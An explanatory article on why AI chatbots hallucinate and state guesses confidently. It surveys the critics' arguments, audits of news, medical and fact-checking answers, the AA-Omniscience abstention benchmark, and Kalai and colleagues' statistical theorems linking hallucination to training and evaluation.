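# Why generative AI systems fail at self-criticism and confuse statistical assumptions with evidence

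## How a chatbot produces an answer, and what critics say is missing

Generative AI systems produce new text, images or code on request. The most familiar are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Each runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. People ask chatbots about illnesses, contracts and mortgages, and often get a correct answer. Wrong answers are usually just as grammatical and sound just as confident.

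Critics attribute this to two defects in how the systems produce replies. First, they say, the systems fail at self-criticism because they have no usable model of their own limits. Second, they say, the systems confuse assumptions with evidence, treating whatever training made likely as if someone had established it.

### From question to reply

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly available weights, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author and a computer scientist at OpenAI. The prompt asked for the day and month, and only if the model knew them.

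The chatbot's software first adds the question to a longer text that may include the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents the user has supplied. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anything outside that window can affect the reply only through what the model learned in training.

Next the software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The model passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. In each layer an operation called attention mixes information between positions, so that the numbers standing for "birthday" come to reflect whose birthday it is. At the end the model has a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

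p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The operator sets the temperature, *T*. A low value concentrates the probability on the top few candidates, and a high value spreads it out. The software draws one token according to these probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. It stops when the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

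Asked the same question about Albert Einstein, a well-trained model will put nearly all the probability on 14 March, because that birthday appears in countless texts. Kalai's birthday is rare or absent in the training text. The model has learned what a date looks like but very little about this one, so the probability spreads over many days and months. The software still draws a token. The same procedure produces recalled facts and guesses, which differ only in the shape of the distribution, and the reader never sees that distribution. In three attempts, DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai's birthday as 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in the autumn.

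Lowering a model's temperature makes its guesses repeatable but no better. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked seven models from 2023 for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia pages, at or near zero temperature, wording each request in 32 slightly different ways. The more readers a person's page had, the more closely the 32 answers agreed (a correlation of 0.72). GPT-4, the best model, gave the right date 54.4% of the time overall and 90.8% of the time when all 32 answers matched. Agreement was therefore a fair sign that the model had retained the date, but it did not guarantee a correct answer.

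### Where the probabilities come from

A new model starts with random numbers for its weights, the adjustable values in its layers. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous amount of text. At each position, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. These adjustments are meant to minimise the average penalty over the text, where the penalty for each token is −log p(actual next token). The penalty is small if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5 and large if it gave it 0.001.

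That formula has no separate term for truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains in a summary for general readers that pretraining text carries no "true/false" labels and that the model sees only positive examples of fluent language. A model that predicts the text well will also state a fact correctly if the text repeats it many times, but it can still get a birthday wrong if the date appears only once or never.

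A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may well add more questions, as if completing a quiz. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies, reinforce the kinds of replies that human raters prefer, or reward it when an automatic check finds a solution correct. The model still produces text one token at a time, but post-training changes how likely each token is. It can therefore make a reply such as "I don't know" more or less likely.

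Many current systems also write working text, often called a chain of thought, before the answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such "reasoning" systems became mainstream after January 2025, and they do substantially better on hard mathematics, coding and science by generating and comparing several answers before choosing one. The model produces the working text by the same sampling as everything else, but the text then stays in the context window, and every later token depends on it. If asked for Kalai's birthday, a reasoning model might write that it recalls no source for the date and then decline to answer, or it might write plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong date.

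### Expectation, evidence and confidence

A commuter who has taken the 8:15 train for years expects it to run. That expectation is a prior, formed from past experience before any news of this morning. A station board showing that the 8:15 is cancelled is evidence about today's train. A language model's prior is everything that training has made likely before the model receives a particular question, and its evidence is what the prompt contains, what a search returns or what a test produces. The model needs a prior even to interpret the question. The problem arises when it answers from that prior despite contrary evidence, like a commuter who sees the cancellation and waits for the train anyway.

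Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 of every 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. She can be well calibrated without knowing whether it will rain tomorrow, as long as she knows how uncertain she is. Abstention means declining to answer, as when a pharmacist tells a customer that he would have to look up the interaction between two drugs. Both depend on a broader ability that psychologists call metacognition, which is monitoring one's own knowledge and acting on what one finds.

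A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as true. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described a closed-end investment fund and DeepSeek gave the name of a buying group. All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context.

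These hallucinations contradict the outside world, but others contradict the prompt itself. In their earlier paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, which can be determined from the question alone, but in ten trials the model answered two or three.

### The two charges

Critics state each charge at different strengths, sometimes within one article, and a good deal of the dispute comes from sliding between them.

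| Charge | Strong form: impossible in principle | Weak form: unreliable in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of self-criticism | A language model cannot monitor its own knowledge. "I'm not sure" is only more text, with no signal of doubt behind it. | Models have some information about their own reliability but use it poorly: they miss errors, overstate confidence and answer where they should abstain. |
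| Assumption taken for evidence | A language model cannot tell what training made likely from what evidence supports, because both reach the output as a single set of probabilities. | Models can follow evidence, but they too often let the learned prior override it or fill a gap, and the reply does not show which of the two it rests on. |

The claims in the two columns need different proof. A strong claim covers every system of this type, so even many failures cannot establish it, but one well-documented capacity of the right kind would refute it. A weak claim is about rates, which differ between models and tasks and can change with each new release.

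### Who makes the charges

The fullest statement of the strong forms of this criticism comes from Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes text generation as a random walk on a graph. The nodes are tokens, the links carry learned probabilities, and an answer is the path sampled. Settings such as temperature change how the walk explores the graph but add no constraint related to truth. In this account, true and false continuations are drawn from the same distribution. Hallucination is therefore the system's normal condition, and an answer is correct when likely text happens to match the facts or when some outside mechanism forces it to.

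They then divide human judgment into seven stages and pair each with a machine counterpart. At the sixth stage, people notice conflict, estimate their confidence and sometimes withhold judgment. They write that "LLMs lack metacognition entirely" and regard a model's expressions of doubt as linguistic constructions. In their view, larger models do not help, and search tools and external memory make the system more convincing without adding to its knowledge.

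They call the result epistemia, a condition in which linguistic plausibility replaces evaluation, so that users feel they know something without having judged it. In the paper, epistemia is a product of the systems' architecture and persists even when the answers are accurate and well calibrated. Writing alone for a wider public in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), Quattrociocchi instead calls it a flaw in how people interpret the models. He still argues there that a model cannot know when it is hallucinating, because it "cannot represent truth in the first ...".

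The experiments behind the argument tested how language models judge news sources. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) used 7,715 English-language news domains, about half of which the rating company NewsGuard labels reliable and half unreliable. Researchers gave the models the text of each homepage and asked for a verdict, a political orientation and keywords to justify their answers. The models had no other information about the outlets, so the researchers could study what training alone had taught them about reliability. In a comparison that Quattrociocchi reports in Scientific American, 50 people and six models rated news sources and gave their reasons. Their verdicts were often similar, but people appealed to outside facts, earlier events and experience, whereas the models' justifications followed patterns of wording. He takes this as a sign that people and models reach the same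 answer in unrelated ways.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that language pairs form with meaning, and that a model's training text supplies only the form. They were writing before ChatGPT existed, about models such as GPT-3. They describe a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. They call this a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by chance. In their view, the coherence that readers find in the output comes from the readers themselves, who habitually look for an intention behind words. Their argument is not mainly about self-checking, but it implies that a model has nothing to check its sentences against, because it has no access to what they mean.

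In Citizens and Technology Lab's *Statistical Inference and (In)correctness* (2026), a scientific consultant concludes that a system that cannot distinguish correct from incorrect statements can be correct only by accident. The consultant gives the example of a chatbot asked to design a building on a flood plain. Most buildings are not on flood plains, so the design will probably ignore floods. The chatbot relies on its learned prior where it should have used evidence about the site. The consultant allows that the system might cope if somebody supplied the building codes and site data, but doubts that a user without expertise would know to supply them. That concession brings the example closer to the weak form of the second charge than one would expect from the general argument.

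In 2024 Gary Smith, an emeritus economics professor at Pomona College, put financial questions to ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini, once each, and reported the results in *Large Language Models Are Often Wrong, Never in Doubt*, published by Mind Matters. Asked whether to borrow for one year at 9% or for ten years at 1%, all three recommended the 9% loan. For a retirement community that charged $3,500 a month plus a nonrefundable $316,000 entry fee, Gemini concluded that the fee lowered the effective rent to $2,422. ChatGPT calculated the return on a life insurance policy as 11,878%. Smith is less concerned with the arithmetic than with the models' failure to flag such a figure, which a person with no training in finance would see cannot be right. He explains this failure much as Bender and her colleagues would: the systems do not understand what words mean, so they cannot assess their own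 answers. *LLMs Can't Be Trusted for Financial Advice* (Smith, 2024) reported the same mixture of authoritative tone and error in three models' responses to 11 prompts.

Another of his tests, conducted with the technology professor Jeffrey Funk, bears on the second charge. They told the three chatbots about a study of five Boston neighborhoods in which children with access to more library books had higher test scores, and asked for a report with recommendations. According to Mind Matters' *At Chronicle of Higher Ed*, all three wrote confident reports that treated the correlation as causal, and none raised the obvious problem that neighborhoods with more books differ in many other ways.

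Smith and two students repeated the finance test in March 2025 with 12 questions and four newer chatbots. Mind Matters' *LLMs Still Cannot be Trusted for Financial Advice* (2025) reports scores out of 12 of 5.0 for ChatGPT-4o, 4.0 for DeepSeek-V2, 3.0 for Grok 3 Beta and 1.5 for Gemini 2. One question described a $999.99 television offered on a rent-to-own plan of 12 payments of $175.50. These figures imply an annual interest rate of 166%, or 213% if the first payment is due at purchase. Grok reported about 187%, "based on similar lease-to-own examples". It used a typical value in place of the evidence in the prompt. All of these are small tests of models that companies have since replaced, and they are best read as a record of what prompted the criticism.

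### Who disputes them

Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the answer, accept that models hallucinate but deny that they must. In the 2026 paper, they trace hallucination to the way developers train and grade models, and deny that it is "an inherent LLM deficiency". OpenAI's summary argues that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. To do that, a model needs some usable signal of its uncertainty. The 2025 paper cites work by Kadavath and colleagues from 2022 as evidence that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answers are accurate. If so, the strong form of the first charge is hard to defend, though the weak form could still be true.

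Jacomy and Borra take a middle position. They argue that some models know some things, in the sense that they answer correctly too consistently for it to be luck, but that the models have no self-knowledge. People are often aware of what they do not know, whereas the models Jacomy and Borra tested showed ignorance only by giving inconsistent answers, which a reader cannot detect from a single reply.

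Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, share Quattrociocchi's worry about fluent text that nobody has checked, and they agree that a language model has no beliefs and bears no responsibility. But they find the random-walk picture too crude, since each probability depends on the whole evolving context and many layers of computation, not on fixed links between words. Their main objection is that he compares a person equipped with instruments, colleagues and institutions to a model on its own. People also misjudge their confidence and mistake correlation for cause, and written records, replication and hostile reviewers catch many of these errors. Telescopes and databases serve knowledge without perceiving or remembering anything, as part of a practice that checks their output. On this account, an evaluation should cover the model together with the people and procedures that question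 it, verify it and answer for its use.

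## How often chatbots are wrong and confident

Smith's tests used about a dozen questions each, too few to yield an error rate. Larger audits from 2025 and 2026 report failure rates from about 10% to 86%. Much of that variation comes from what the auditors asked, what they counted as a failure and which answers they included in the total when calculating the rate.

### News questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a test of news answers that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search the web. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organizers did not choose them for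 difficulty. The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 of them without being told which assistant had produced each one.

They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, though not all of these issues were factual errors. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers) and included missing links and links to pages that do not support the claim. Accuracy problems affected 20%, where "significant" meant an error that could materially mislead a reader. Missing context affected 14%. An answer could have more than one type of issue.

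| Assistant | Answers rated | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual errors, excluding misquotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% | 135 (20%) |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% | 124 (18%) |
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% | 94 (14%) |
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% | 111 (16%) |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest factual errors. Its problems were with sources and quotations. Journalists found significant quotation problems in 20% of the Gemini answers with direct quotations. When misquotations are counted as inaccuracies, all four assistants have rates between 18% and 22%. As a summary of how often news answers are misleading about the facts, one in five is better than 45%.

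The reported numbers may be too high for two reasons. Every prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users do this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing failures. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, because they are pressing AI companies for more control over how assistants use their journalism. However, the journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and project teams rechecked every issue that a journalist had marked as significant.

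The journalists did not score tone, so the evidence on confidence consists of the refusal rate and examples. The assistants were asked 3,113 questions, including extra ones on local stories, and refused to answer 17 of them, or 0.5%. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied in Finnish that they had not been, and suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

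In late May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis died and Leo XIV was elected, three assistants named Francis as the current pope. Copilot's reply also gave the date of his death, but Copilot did not catch the contradiction. This is a small example of both failing at self-criticism and confusing statistical assumptions with evidence, although one reply is not enough to tell whether the outdated claim came from training or from an old web page.

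The EBU was still quoting the October 2025 figures at a United Nations side event in summer 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### Health, climate and public services

Harder questions produced a higher failure rate in an audit published in the journal BMJ Open. Researchers from the University of Alberta, Loughborough University and elsewhere put 50 medical questions to each of five chatbots and judged half of the 250 answers "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, as the Press Association reported in LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says*. Grok had the highest share of problematic answers at 58%, followed by ChatGPT at 52% and Meta AI at 50%. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

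Some of these prompts were adversarial, meaning their wording made a bad answer more likely. For example, "Which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy to treat cancer?" presupposes that some are. A good reply has to reject that premise, but the chatbots seldom refused to answer or added adequate caveats. The result is informative about people who arrive with a false belief, but it isn't the error rate for an average medical question. The models were also old by the time the results appeared. The researchers explain the errors by saying that chatbots "do not reason or weigh evidence". This is a strong form of the claim that chatbots confuse statistical assumptions with evidence, and a count of bad answers cannot establish it.

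Error rates are lower for plainer questions and newer models. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, reviewers checked 44 answers about a wrist cartilage injury. They found inaccurate or misleading statements in eight answers, four of 11 from Copilot and four of 11 from Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found none in the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity, and no answer contained potentially harmful advice. But 11 answers per chatbot is a very small sample. A chatbot that was wrong 24% of the time would still get all 11 right about once in 20 attempts.

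University College London tested 33 models on climate science for UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, the models answered straightforward questions correctly about 90% of the time. Accuracy averaged 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili. Even the strongest models scored 71% to 77% when judging whether new evidence supported or contradicted an established claim. This result is more relevant to whether AI systems confuse statistical assumptions with evidence, because models can't do the task by recall alone.

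In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major errors by Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT over five months, in answers about fake images and false claims then circulating online. Some of the errors came after the charity had published a correction. The report's count is not an error rate, and the fact-checkers were asking about material that had already misled people.

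For a later report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on topics such as voter identification and asylum support. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation surrounding the more sensitive questions. When the chatbots were wrong, they mostly gave old figures as current or rules for one part of the UK as rules for all of it.

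TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and describes several of the errors. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. On some days several models correctly dated England's last major football trophy to 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on others they said 2022. Asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini gave 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out that it had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals of 1 August. Gemini presented the number as a statistic, although nobody had published it.

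Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, thinks the main problem is that chatbots sound equally confident whether an answer is right, out of date or about something that has not happened yet. The clearest warning was that some answers changed when the question was repeated, as happened with Jacomy and Borra's birth dates.

### Two cases involving Copilot

Audits measure how often chatbots are wrong but provide little information about the consequences. In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had spent decades reporting on court cases, entered his own name into Copilot. It falsely described him as a child abuser, an escaped psychiatric patient and a swindler of widows. The most likely explanation is that his name appears as the reporter's in many texts about such crimes, and Copilot turned that statistical association into a claim that he had committed them.

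In the other case, West Midlands Police supported banning fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa in November 2025. Its intelligence report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told members of Parliament that the error came from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that it had come from Copilot.

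Bernklau knew at once that the answers about him were false, but the police did not realize the match was invented, which they would have found by checking a list of past fixtures. The match did its damage because it passed through an institution whose job includes checking, so Cabitza and Colombo's point about judging a model together with the people who check it applies here.

### Counting the answers that should have been "I don't know"

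Most audits mark an answer as good or bad and do not measure whether a chatbot knows when to stop. A benchmark called AA-Omniscience does, by scoring abstentions separately from errors. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched it in November 2025. The original version has 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and an abstention counts as zero. Scaled to run from −100 to 100, the result is:

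score = % right − % wrong

A model that answers every question and gets half right scores 0, as does a model that declines every question. On an exam that counts only right answers, the first model would score 50% and the second 0%.

The company also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The rate is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. Right answers are therefore not in the denominator. Live in the Future's blog post *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* reported a rate of 86% and an accuracy of 57% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The blogger misread the rate, dividing 86 by 57 and concluding that the model gives 1.51 confident wrong answers for every right one.

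The two inputs are correct, but the conclusion is not. An earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page lists GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, with 57% accuracy and a score of 20. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered 57 − 20 = 37% of all questions wrongly. It declined or only partly answered the other 6%. The reported rate is 37/(37 + 6), or 86%, but the number of wrong answers per right one is 37/57, or about 0.65. This is still a poor result, since GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43 of every 100 questions correctly and gave a false answer to 37 of those.

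In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. This lowered most scores, so old and new scores are not comparable. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. In early September, Artificial Analysis had listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the original version with 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1.

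The same calculation separates each model's knowledge from its tendency to guess. It starts with the published accuracy and score for Fable 5.1, and with the score and hallucination rate for Carbon.

| Model (version of the test) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (original) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
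| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

*Shares are approximate and may not add up to 100 because of rounding.*

Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Carbon but scores lower because it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, since a model that declined to answer every question would have a rate of zero.

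Carbon's result bears on the strong form of the first charge. It is very unlikely that Carbon declined questions at random. About 93% of the answers it gave were right, so random refusal would imply that it could answer about 93% of the whole test correctly, and the best accuracy any model has reached on this version is 68%. Carbon must mostly be declining questions that it would have got wrong. We can't tell from the score how it does this. It may respond to something about its own state, or only to cues in the question, such as an obscure name.

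### What has improved, and why audits lag

None of these series goes back to 2023. The longest like-for-like record from a consumer audit is the BBC's, whose journalists rated 362 answers from December 2024 and 237 from May and June 2025. The EBU and BBC reported that the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. Nearly all of that gain came from Gemini and Copilot, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the progress.

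Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen more steeply. When the test came out, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 soon afterwards, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed mainly to greater accuracy. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 44.

Consumer chatbots, by contrast, declined to answer less often over time. The BBC's first round had 13 refusals, 12 of them from Gemini, and its second had one. In NewsGuard's tests, which the EBU and BBC cite, chatbots left 31% of questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard attributes this change to web search, which gave the chatbots material to answer every question, and links the change to a rise in false answers.

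Chatbots also still invent references after several generations of models. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* tested three chatbots on rosacea, a common skin disease, and found that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were between 10.0% and 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

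Audits of consumer products lag behind the technology because people rate the answers. The EBU project needed 271 journalists, and more than four months passed between the last answer and publication. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the model behind the free ChatGPT answers, with a version of GPT-5. The organizers chose free versions because most people use them, but companies tend to reserve their strongest models for subscribers. Artificial Analysis can score a new model much faster, but it measures recall on exam questions. It does not test the product people use, with its search results, standing instructions and default model.

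## Why text prediction yields guesses that look like facts

The audits counted errors in finished products, where an outdated web page or a loaded question can also produce a wrong answer. Some errors originate earlier, in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues explained these errors mathematically in Nature in April 2026, after a first version in September 2025. They consider a case in which the training text contains no false statements. A model that learns to predict this text well will still produce false statements, and for some kinds of fact, their number can be estimated from the training text.

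This needs proof because a model can easily avoid errors. It could answer "I don't know" to everything, or recite documents from its training text word for word. Neither model would produce a falsehood, but both would predict new text very badly. The theorems concern models that predict well.

### Producing an answer and checking one

Every plausible text that a model might produce on a subject, such as a statement of someone's birthday, is either valid or an error. In a hypothetical test called "is it valid?", a program has to label each text as one or the other. Half of the test items are valid texts, chosen in proportion to how often they appear in the training text. The other half are errors, all equally likely to be chosen. A program that sorts items into two groups is a binary classifier, and researchers have studied for decades why classifiers make mistakes.

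This test works on a language model without further training, because the model assigns every text a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Kalai and colleagues label a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. That threshold is the probability each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.

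Their first theorem connects the two tasks:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items that it mislabels. |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ (delta), is the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. If errors far outnumber valid texts and δ is small, the error rate is at least about twice the misclassification rate.

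The factor of two follows from the design of the test. The |E| errors make up half of the test in equal proportions, so each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. If the model accepts an error as valid, it must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|, or the rule would have rejected it. The error therefore appears in the model's output at least twice as often as in the test.

The opposite mistake is to reject valid texts. If the model does this often, much of the real text lies below the threshold, and when δ is small, a similar share of the model's output must lie there too. There are only |V| valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they can make up very little of that output, and the rest consists of errors.

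An unknown birthday has 365 possible dates, one valid and 364 wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. It is right about the wrong dates but misclassifies the valid one, which makes up half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

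The theorem also implies that if a model rarely produces errors, and the other two terms are small, its probabilities must separate valid texts from errors fairly well. True and false continuations do come from a single distribution, as Quattrociocchi says, but that distribution can still give them very different probabilities. This is only a modest point in the models' favor, because the errors in the test are random and many are easy to reject, and because a chatbot that samples its reply token by token never applies the rule to what it has written.

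The errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of real text, so a system that produced whole paragraphs at once would face the same bound. Critics often blame hallucination on models writing one word at a time, but any probability distribution over whole documents is mathematically equivalent to a set of next-word probabilities. People also speak one word at a time, as Kalai and colleagues remark in the 2025 version.

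### Why training keeps the model calibrated

A model can avoid the bound if δ is large, as a model that always answers "I don't know" does. If 5% of real answers are "I don't know", all of the model's output lies above the threshold but only 5% of real text does, so δ is 0.95 and the theorem no longer implies any errors.

Pretraining pushes δ toward zero. It trains the model to minimise cross-entropy, the average of the penalty −log p over real text. Suppose that 60% of a model's output lies above the threshold but 70% of real text does. Multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor *s* slightly greater than 1, then rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1, makes 70% of real text slightly more probable and the other 30% slightly less. This lowers the average penalty. If the shares were reversed, a factor slightly below 1 would lower it.

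At *s* = 1, the slope of the penalty equals the difference between the two shares, so its size is δ. If no small adjustment of this kind can lower the penalty, δ must be zero. Large models are flexible enough to make such adjustments during training, so their δ should end up small.

There is some evidence that it does. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The charts are indirect support because picking one of four options differs from writing free text. But δ is a weaker requirement than full calibration. It compares two shares at a single threshold, whereas full calibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every level.

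The theorem therefore applies to pretrained models, before developers turn them into assistants. In the 2025 version, Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for these pretrained models. A program that answered only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Post-training can teach a chatbot to admit more often that it doesn't know, but the researchers argue that chatbots still guess, largely because the usual tests reward it.

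### Facts that appear only once

To predict a model's error rate, we need to know how often it would fail the "is it valid?" test. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no rule, so no learning method can recover them if the training text never mentions them. For these facts, the number of errors depends on how many of the ones that come up later are missing from the training text. Those missing facts seem impossible to count, because the text doesn't contain them.

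Alan Turing devised an estimate for problems of this kind, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, ten of them of species she saw only once, Turing's estimate of the chance that her next sighting will be a new species is 10/100, or 10%. Many one-off sightings suggest that many species are still unseen, whereas if she had seen every species dozens of times, she would expect few new ones. Statisticians call the total probability of everything unseen the missing mass.

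Kalai and colleagues apply this estimate to facts. Their singleton rate is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

In the ideal case, the model gets the singletons right and makes its errors on birthdays missing from the training text. The singletons only indicate how many birthdays are missing. To show that this estimate is nearly exact, the supplement by Kalai and colleagues describes a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every birthday in its training text, even those that appear once. For the others, it says "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in real text, and otherwise picks a random date. With a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, give or take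 a small sampling error.

The lower bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The term with N allows for bad luck in sampling, and it shrinks slowly as N grows. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is at least 7.7% for a million examples and at least 19.3% for ten billion. The guarantee of "about 20%" therefore applies only to very large training sets, which the companies use.

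The proof uses the fact that a birthday missing from the training text cannot affect training, so we can imagine that someone draws the missing birthdays at random after the model is finished. Whatever labels the model gives to the possible dates, it will on average mislabel half of the test items about these people. The first theorem doubles that half, so the error rate is close to the whole missing mass.

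Country capitals are at the other extreme. Nearly all of them appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound predicts no errors. Models do rarely get them wrong. Jacomy and Borra found the same pattern within birth dates alone. Models gave consistent dates for famous people and varying dates for obscure people.

The singleton result extends earlier work by two of the same researchers. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered models that generate statements without a prompt and cannot say "I don't know". One example was a statement that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If half of all such statements appear only once in the training text, about half of those a calibrated model generates will be made up. Kalai and Vempala distinguished these arbitrary facts from systematic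 ones, such as 572 < 120523, and found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about the systematic ones, which it can work out from a rule even if the training text never states them.

### Errors about things that appear often

Some errors have nothing to do with rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although counting letters follows a simple rule. Kalai and colleagues attribute the failure to the model receiving the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter in its working text and counted correctly. The two models probably had similar training data, so their different results more likely came from how they handled the task.

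The problem is easier to see in trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model can use only the words "out of". It must therefore give "her mind" the same probability in both cases, and the same is true of "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time. Using more of the preceding words would help, but adding more training text would not.

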